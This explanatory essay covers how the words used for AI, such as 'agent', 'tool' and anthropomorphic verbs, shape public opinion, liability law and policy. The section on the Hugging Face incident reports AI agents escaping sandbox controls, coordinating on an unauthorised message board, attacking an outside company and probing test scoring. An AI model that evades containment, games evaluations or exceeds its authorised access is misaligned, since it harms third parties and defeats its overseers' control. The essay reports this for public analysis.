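The weight given to advice measures how far someone moves towards it, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Someone who expects a share to cost $100, sees advice of $120 and settles on $110 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Chacon and colleagues found in both studies that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice, whatever the task.

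This is some of the best evidence that a name can change behaviour, but why it does so is less clear. "Algorithm" suggests a calculation, while many people associate chatbots with fluent conversation and invented facts. Someone who knows nothing else about the source may reasonably infer that "algorithm" and "chatbot" refer to different products.

The syllable "bot" may also put people off. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, had 59 Americans rate 25 technology terms on a scale from −4 for bad to 4 for good. "Bot" was the only one with a negative average, at −0.38, while "laptop" scored highest at 2.11. "Automated system" scored 1.38 and "autonomous system" 1.05. People generally gave lower ratings to things they thought acted on their own more often, but those terms were also less familiar, and either could explain the ratings. "Software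 agent" was the least familiar term, though the study came several years before companies began selling AI "agents" to the public. Everyone rated all 25 terms, so this was not a wording experiment.

### The same articles with and without "thinking"

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether anthropomorphic language in articles about AI changes readers' views. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions before and after reading one of five packets of seven or eight pages.

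Two packets explained large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two explained the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as Netflix. The researchers made each pair by editing neutral explanatory articles into an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version. In the anthropomorphic version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

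The questions covered five subjects. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They rated how strongly they agreed that humans might lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn it off. They also judged whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

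Hou and colleagues compared how much readers' answers changed on average after each of the two versions. If agreement that humans might lose control rose by 0.3 points after the anthropomorphic version and by 0.2 after the other, the estimated effect of the language would be 0.1 points. Some questions differed before and after the reading, which could itself change the answers, but both groups got the same questions, so this effect should cancel out.

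An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect but can't provide evidence that there is none. The researchers therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is no effect.

BF₀₁ is the inverse of that ratio, so a high value favours no effect. By a common convention, a ratio above 3 in either direction is moderate evidence, and anything smaller is inconclusive. Readers can multiply the ratio by the odds they gave beforehand to get their updated odds. If they thought an effect and no effect equally likely, a BF₀₁ of 5 raises the chance of no effect to five in six.

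When the data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility, loss of control and safety testing. The data were inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. The edits sometimes changed who appeared to be acting. For example, one version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other described them as algorithms "that companies use to make predictions". Readers of the second version still did not put noticeably more responsibility on developers.

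The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which critics of anthropomorphic language mostly have in mind. The results for seven outcomes favoured no effect, but those for loss of control and for the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive, and weak evidence suggested that the wording changed views on AI teachers. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, so data can favour no effect over a moderate one and still be compatible with a very small one. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis expecting effects half as large and one and a half times as large, and got broadly similar results.

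### How strong a warning has to be

Reading the Doomsday packet in a single session changed some of the participants' views. Afterwards, they considered AI worse for society (BF₁₀ ≈ 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (BF₁₀ ≈ 37). The result for society is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about testing changed, and without a second group for comparison, the effect of that change can't be separated from the effect of the packet.

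The data favoured no effect from the eight pages of warnings on some measures: how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers, and their overall view of whether AI would replace workers. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, which one might expect such warnings to affect most.

Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading, and used a language model to count the anthropomorphic phrases. Readers of the doomsday packet used more of them afterwards. The researchers call this evidence strong, but the published Bayes factor of 2.67 is weak by the usual convention. For the other packets, the evidence slightly favoured no difference between the two versions, so there is little sign that readers picked up the vocabulary.

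Much shorter warnings had a much smaller effect in an earlier survey of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, added one sentence to a definition of AI. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both, and some neither. The researchers averaged each participant's answers on developing, funding and banning AI into a support score from 0 to 4.

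Support averaged 2.59 among participants who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the two sentences was statistically significant. Participants who read both averaged 2.55, which is consistent with the frames offsetting each other, but the differences are too small to establish this. Pictures of friendly devices or film villains made no significant difference on their own. But support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with the Terminator and another murderous film robot. Everyone, including the group that read neither sentence, had also read a definition of AI that referred to computers "being able to think for themselves", so the experiment couldn't measure how that phrase affected opinion.

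### An assistant that acts alone or feels pleasure

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. The researchers changed the facts about Corion instead of just the wording, varying its autonomy and its sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

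In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the version without autonomy, Corion stayed off until someone switched it on. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" in the breeze, while the non-sentient Corion felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

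Participants rated the extent to which Corion had a mind. Psychologists call this kind of judgment mind perception, and often divide it into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. The other questions were about AI in general. The table gives the results of the first experiment, on autonomy, and the second, on sentience. Each had about 250 participants. The margins of error come from the published confidence intervals.

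| Judgement | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind (0–100) | +28 ± 5 | +45 ± 5 |
| AIs deserve moral treatment (1–7) | +0.63 ± 0.36 | +0.34 ± 0.35 |
| AI may be harmful (1–7) | +0.48 ± 0.42 | +0.53 ± 0.41 |
| Support for banning advanced AI (1–7) | +0.24 ± 0.48 | +0.60 ± 0.49 |

Describing Corion as having one capacity also raised ratings of the other. Participants who read only that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, and those who read only that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. A company that describes its product as acting independently may therefore lead some people to think the product has feelings.

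The third and fourth experiments varied autonomy and sentience together, with 741 and 1,451 people. Autonomy raised perceived harm both times, though by less than in the first experiment, while sentience had no significant effect on perceived harm. Sentience increased support for bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed the context by the third experiment. The fourth experiment removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" but kept the descriptions, and the results were largely similar. This suggests that the descriptions accounted for most of the effects, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to see the labels or not.

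Even without autonomy or sentience, Corion had a boss and colleagues, and the text called it "themselves". The experiments therefore measured what these capacities added to a character that participants already had some reason to see as a person.

### Perceived threat and support for bans

In all three experiments that varied autonomy, greater autonomy made AI seem more threatening but did not significantly increase support for bans. This is puzzling because, within each experiment, people who thought AI more harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some systems, as were people who trusted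 the government.

A correlation like this doesn't show that frightening people will make them want regulation. Someone who dislikes technology in general may see more danger in AI and also favour bans, without either opinion causing the other.

The experiments also don't rule out an effect of fear on policy. In the largest one, autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations. If support for bans rose by roughly half as much, in line with the correlations, the increase would be about 0.06. With 1,451 participants, the margin of error is about 0.10, so an effect that small could easily have gone undetected.

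The questions also tested support for regulation narrowly, because they asked only about bans on advanced AI. One was a ban on "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant that turns itself on. Someone worried about Corion might reject a ban and still want safety tests or a licence. More specific threats may have clearer effects. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation, though only among people who knew more about technology.

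### What people call AI unprompted

The researchers chose the words in all these experiments. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 types with the help of software that groups texts of similar meaning.

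No single metaphor dominated. Ten percent of people compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and another 10 percent compared it to a brain. Search engines made up 9 percent, assistants and robots 8 percent each, computers 7 percent, teachers 3 percent, and friends 2 percent. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, compared AI to a thief, usually because it uses other people's writing and art. "Agent" was not among the 20 types, although "assistant" is close in meaning.

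To measure anthropomorphism, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. The share of such metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while computers and search engines became less so. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41 percent on the researchers' measure, while the competence they implied fell slightly.

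People who used metaphors that described AI as warm or competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their qualities raised this to 21 percent.

These findings don't show that metaphors create trust. People who already like AI are likely to compare it to a friend, much as people who dislike nanotechnology are likely to call it risky. Experience could produce both the metaphor and the trust, and answering the metaphor question first may have influenced what people said about trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Differences between groups also count against a simple link. Women used more anthropomorphic metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older people used more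 of them than younger people and trusted it more.

Journalists may have contributed to the change over time by using more human language, but companies were also releasing chatbots that held more natural conversations, and people may have been describing what they had used. Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, so they couldn't track whether a person's metaphor changed after their first conversation with a chatbot.

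How a system presents itself can matter as well as how others describe it. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested a financial adviser with more or less human-like designs on 1,256 people. Overall, people who found the adviser more human trusted it more, which was associated with seeing less risk in its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, finding it more human was associated with seeing more risk. The study assigned the designs at random, but this analysis used how human each person found the adviser, so part of the result is a correlation.

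### Why one word can matter more than eight pages

The amount of information people get only from the wording matters more than the amount of text, which can't explain why Langer and colleagues found an effect and Hou and colleagues mostly did not. Readers of the paragraph about Chris knew almost nothing about the software except its name. Hou's participants read pages of explanation that were nearly identical in both versions, which probably answered many of the questions that a word like "think" might otherwise have answered.

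The experiments also asked about subjects that were not equally familiar to participants. Participants had never heard of Chris's software or of Corion, so a few words could form their whole opinion. By 2026 most of them had probably heard about AI's effects on society for years, so one more article added little. The Corion results fit this explanation. In the first experiment, the effect of autonomy shrank as the questions moved further from what participants had just read. Autonomy changed views of Corion's own mind by about 1.5 standard deviations, views of AI's harmfulness by 0.28, and support for bans by a non-significant 0.12.

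Telling people new facts about AI affects them more than changing the words used for it. Pauketat and colleagues showed that people find AI somewhat more threatening after reading that a machine sets its own goals. They did not show that calling a chatbot "autonomous" frightens people. A name could have a similar effect if people read it as a claim about what the machine can do, as many drivers seem to have done with "Autopilot".

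None of these studies tested the gradual influence that critics of anthropomorphic language may fear most. Hou and colleagues measured opinions immediately after one session, among people who had probably read many times that AI "thinks". Cheng and colleagues tracked changes over more than a year but couldn't control what anyone read. A better test would show different vocabulary to different readers of a news app for several months, then compare their opinions. It could also show some readers both vocabularies.

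None of these experiments tested whether people given the same detailed description of an AI system would blame someone different for a mistake, or support different rules, depending on whether they were told it was an "agent" or a "tool". Researchers could separate the effect of the word from the effect of autonomy by pairing each name with two descriptions of a shopping program, one that asks before every purchase and one that buys things by itself.

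## "Agent" and "tool" in law and oversight

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues found that describing an AI system to participants as an "agent" instead of a "tool" changed how they allocated responsibility. Courts and legislators also have to decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. The law attributes a tool's effects to the person or firm that uses or makes it. American law has mostly refused to shift any of that responsibility to software, even in statutes that use the word "agent", which might suggest such a shift.

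### Three meanings of "agent"

Suppose a customer tells a shopping program to book a flight for under $500, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. Whether the program is an agent, and who should pay for the ticket, depends on what "agent" means.

Computer scientists usually call a program an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, a textbook definition broad enough to include a thermostat. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, define an agent more narrowly as software that can make plans to suit its circumstances when the results of its actions are uncertain. Neither definition covers who must pay for harm the software causes.

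In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. If the customer had given a human travel agent the same limit, the $900 ticket would bind her only if the airline could reasonably believe the agent had authority to spend that much. She could then recover her loss from the agent. Software can't take on that share of the responsibility because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, it can't pay damages or appear in court. The standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

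Marketers use "agent" for a product that does chores. The law firm Proskauer lists early examples, including Gemini 2.0, Google's model "for the agentic era", and OpenAI's Operator, which the firm calls "an AI tool". The marketing suggests that the product works for the customer. A human agent is legally required to do so, a duty that Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes as "one of the highest standards of care imposed by law". But a company selling a shopping agent could take commission from airlines and write terms that make the customer responsible for checking every purchase. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have thought hard about incomplete instructions but much less about loyalty or the other people an agent deals with.

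Treating software as a legal agent could help or hurt the people it injures. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer took every precaution, while the owner of a tool is usually liable only for their own carelessness. But an employer can often escape liability if the employee was acting for private purposes. A delivery firm is liable if its driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but probably not if the driver had taken the van to visit a friend in another city. A company whose AI did something nobody asked for could try a similar defense, which would not make sense if the AI were treated as a tool, like a van with faulty brakes.

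### The "electronic agent" of 1999

A simpler version of this problem arose in contract law when companies' computers began ordering goods from one another. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, calls the programs that do this "electronic agents". The version before the Maine Legislature defines an electronic agent as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records without a person reviewing what it does. Ohio's version, reproduced by Trellis, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions.

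The official commentary on the model law describes an electronic agent as "a tool" of the person who employs it. So the statute uses "agent" for something its drafters regarded as a tool, and a company can't get out of an order by arguing that its computer placed it. The drafters also expected that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt.

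Under these rules the customer would probably have to pay for the $900 ticket. The Act lets people cancel a mistake they make while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. Here the mistake came from the customer's own program, so she would have to seek compensation from the company that sold it to her.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt claimed the difference in price, 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. On 14 February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.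 The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees, Mondaq reports.

The case became famous for an argument that Air Canada may not have meant to make. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the suggestion remarkable (quoted in Sookman, 2024). According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), the airline was represented by an employee who may not have been a lawyer, and apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it.

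Air Canada would have been liable even if the tribunal had accepted the word "agent" for its chatbot. Companies are normally responsible for what their human agents tell customers in the course of their work, so an employee who gave the same wrong answer by telephone would have made the airline liable too. The tribunal instead treated the chatbot as part of the website, like a page of text. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another, and it ordered Air Canada to pay.

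*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. A program that spends a customer's money or deletes a company's files would raise harder questions about who had authorised what. But the case is an early example of a tribunal holding a business, rather than its software, responsible for what the software did.

### California rules out one defence

California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis, and approved the final version by 78 to 0 that September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability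 for AI harm* (2025), Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't make companies liable for everything their AI does. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer still has to prove, for example, that the company was careless. The company can still present evidence about what caused the loss and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

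A company can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted alone, but it can still make a similar argument, that no reasonable developer would have expected the AI to act as it did. Software that is given more freedom may act in more surprising ways, but a developer that knows its product behaves unpredictably will find it hard to say that it had no warning. The dispute is then about the company's tests, records and previous incidents instead of whether the software was an agent.

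The public seems unlikely to excuse companies because a machine made the decision. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans about identical employment and unemployment decisions made by either a human or an algorithm. People judged the algorithm more harshly and were slightly more likely to take legal action over its bad decisions. The survey compared software with a person, so it can't show whether people would respond differently to "agent" than to "tool".

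### Bills against AI personhood

Some states have gone further and ruled out holding software itself legally responsible for anything. Laws passed in Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the landscape. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. A Missouri bill from the same year would stop developers from escaping liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

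These measures change little for now, because no American court has treated an AI as a person. They guard against an idea that once had some official support. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters could point out that companies are legal persons too, and that a robot with its own insurance might pay victims faster than a lawsuit against its maker would. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use such a status to avoid responsibility. If the robot had no money, its victims would then have nobody to sue for compensation.

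### "Autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", and California's AB 316 uses almost the same words. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no person has specified exactly, even if a person has to type in the input. Only a system that needs a person to control every step has too little autonomy.

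Both a spam filter and a program that runs a company's purchasing therefore meet the test. The guidelines separate AI from ordinary software mainly by another part of the definition, whether the system infers how to produce its output. Greater autonomy doesn't automatically bring stricter rules. A program that sorts job applications counts as high-risk because of its use, whether it only ranks candidates or also arranges interviews and sends rejections.

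The Act deals with goal-directed behaviour more directly in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to comply with these rules. Under the code, one of the main risks that developers should assess is "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Companies therefore have to examine a model's tendencies as well as its uses, whatever they call the product. But the Act exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

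The European Union is also making it easier to treat software as a faulty product. Its revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving the manufacturer was careless.

### Agent washing

Some companies benefit from calling their software autonomous when it isn't. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies offering AI agents had real ones. It accused the others of "agent washing", or relabeling chatbots, assistants and older office automation as agents.

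The estimate depends on how Gartner defined "agent", because there is no agreed minimum level of autonomy. A program that drafts an email and waits for approval might qualify under one definition and not another. This vagueness also protects sellers, because the claim that a product is an "agent" is much harder to disprove than the claim that it completes a purchase without human help.

In April 2025, American prosecutors relied on a claim of the second kind, and didn't need to define "agent", when they charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors. The founder had raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

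Agent washing can mislead customers into leaving software unsupervised when it still needs watching, as critics say the name "Full Self-Driving" does for Tesla's cars. It can also make sensible people doubt that any AI agents do much on their own, although OpenAI found in July 2026 that some do.

### Who broke into Hugging Face?

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on the models got around the controls, shared information on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

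In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research make the agents the subject of most of their sentences. They describe agents that "believed" things about the scoring system, helped their "peers" and "realized" that the attack was unethical. This anthropomorphic language helped them explain the agents' behaviour, which was their task. They concluded, for instance, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They inferred these motives from the reasoning that the models wrote down as they worked, which may not be a full account of what drove them. The report covers OpenAI in less detail because the company's response to the incident was outside the investigation's scope.

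OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins by saying that "OpenAI models" circumvented controls. It uses "we" mostly for the investigation and repairs, but also for some awkward facts, such as the decision to run the tests with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. In the best-known sentence, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

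That last phrase is accurate only in a narrow sense. Hugging Face was not the target OpenAI gave the agents, but the company had explicitly prompted a model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", as Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes.

"Warning shot" also directs attention to the future and to the whole industry. A warning shot normally hits nobody, but this attack hit Hugging Face. Cotra independently called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, so the phrase wasn't just public relations. Both people who want stricter rules and companies that sell agents have reasons to stress what the agents did by themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the attack highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity.

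On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* at first puts "agents" in quotation marks and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeatedly made OpenAI the subject of his sentences and rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". The *Wall Street Journal* report that quotes him, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), still describes the attackers as "rogue OpenAI agents".

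| Account | Main subject of the verbs | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | The agents | "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack" |
| OpenAI | The models for the break-in, "we" for the response | "OpenAI models circumvented controls" |
| California Attorney General | The company | "OpenAI ignored or missed signs" |

The three accounts largely agree on what happened. California's complaint also describes "autonomous AI agents" that launched a cyberattack, and its case depends on their autonomy, because software that only followed orders would be less dangerous to the public. OpenAI's account supports part of the state's case. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests then resumed. Axios reported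 these findings under a headline that made the company the subject, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Changing the subject of a sentence can also introduce mistakes. A group of 15 states accused OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible and was using it only for internal research.

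An OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has not so far argued that its agents, rather than the company, were responsible. The spokesperson's reply may hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since a developer should plan for a problem the whole industry knows about. The state says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on any of these points.

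### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The dispute over "tool" and "agent" began before AI agents were sold. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid many dangers by building "tool AI", which would make suggestions for a person to act on, as Google Maps does with routes. Critics replied, correctly, that companies would turn the tools into agents because customers would pay more for software that did the whole job.

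In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different version of the tool view. By calling AI a tool, they mean that people can and should stay in control of it. They don't deny that it can act on its own, and they expect its effects to be as large as those of electricity or the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to find problems. Companies can also keep control without giving a model perfect values, by limiting its access, monitoring it, keeping records and building in ways to shut it off, much as they do with other hazardous systems.

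Others think the word "tool" distracts from the main danger. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that a system becomes more agentic as people specify less about how it should reach a goal and as it acts more directly on the world. An inspector can list the ways a drill might fail but may not anticipate the route a system finds to its goal, so checking the intended uses is not enough. They also insist that recognising agency in software doesn't relieve its makers of responsibility.

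The July break-in is a serious problem for the idea that slow adoption provides protection, because it happened during testing, before any customer had the model that did most of the damage. The controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also have to withstand software that, unlike electricity, looks for weaknesses in them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is hard to describe as a tool malfunctioning.

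But the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how to respond. OpenAI's sandboxes had a route to the internet, and a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. Safety engineers in other industries would recognise both failures. OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring, which fit the "normal technology" approach. The investigators found that the agents were trying to pass a test people had set them, often an impossible one, and found no sign of a plan to seize power. Someone who reads "rogue AI" in a headline could easily miss how much depended on how OpenAI set up the test.

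People on both sides can accept that a company is liable for its software, as with a tool, and that inspectors should test how the software pursues goals, as with an agent. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several forecasters who expect much faster and more dangerous progress agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems. They still disagree about how far governments should restrict the development of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limiting development to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. Supporters of restrictions answer that defences take time to build, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once copies have spread.

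## How governments renamed AI safety and then AI itself

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" to try to change how people think about it without renaming it. Governments have changed the names themselves. In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. In September 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A mathematician had originally chosen "artificial intelligence" to avoid other people's vocabulary.

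### A title for a summer workshop

In August 1955, John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on what their proposal called "artificial intelligence". They based the project on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation gave them a little over half the money they requested.

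McCarthy had recently been editing a book with one of those colleagues, Claude Shannon, under the neutral title *Automata Studies*. He was disappointed that many of the papers were about the mathematics of simple machines and few were about intelligence, so he wanted the workshop's title to make its goal clear. He also wanted to avoid "cybernetics", the established term for the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. He later said he had not wanted to have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

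Some people at the workshop disliked the new term. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a program that proved theorems in logic, went on calling their work "complex information processing" for years. Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play draughts, thought "artificial" made the work sound phony, the same complaint Trump would make 70 years later.

The complaint has some basis, because "artificial" can mean either made by people or fake. Artificial light is real light, but an artificial flower isn't a real flower. McCarthy wanted real intelligence made by people. He later admitted that nobody had much liked the name, but he had to call it something.

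### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Under its founding document, the institute was to check advanced models for capabilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, harmful effects on society, weak safeguards, and the possibility of people losing control of a system.

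On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration.

In the announcement, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". He also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would form a team with the Home Office to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the exclusion of bias. If a bank's software unfairly turned down loan applicants from one ethnic group, many people would call that a safety problem, but few would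 call it a security problem.

Kyle's promise was still mostly accurate. In May 2024, under its old name, the institute published results on chemical and biological knowledge, hacking, autonomous action and how easily a model's safeguards could be bypassed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The research agenda it published three months after the renaming covered criminal misuse, but also loss of control and the ways AI might manipulate people. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, though a newcomer would be unlikely to guess at such work from the word "security".

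### The American institute loses more than a word

The American AI Safety Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that writes technical standards. It grew out of President Biden's AI policy, and Trump revoked the policy's main order on his first day back in office. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that a new agreement for the institute's research partners no longer contained the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and that partners were asked to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

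The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But the official list of duties kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the voluntary agreements that let the government examine companies' models. It also gave the centre two jobs with a more nationalist purpose, which were to examine rival countries' models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation abroad. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

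| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name in 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Work that continued | Tests for weapons and cyber risks, research on loss of control | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, voluntary agreements with companies |
| Work that officials dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and "responsible AI" |
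| Work that officials added | Criminal misuse | Tests of rivals' models, opposition to foreign regulation |

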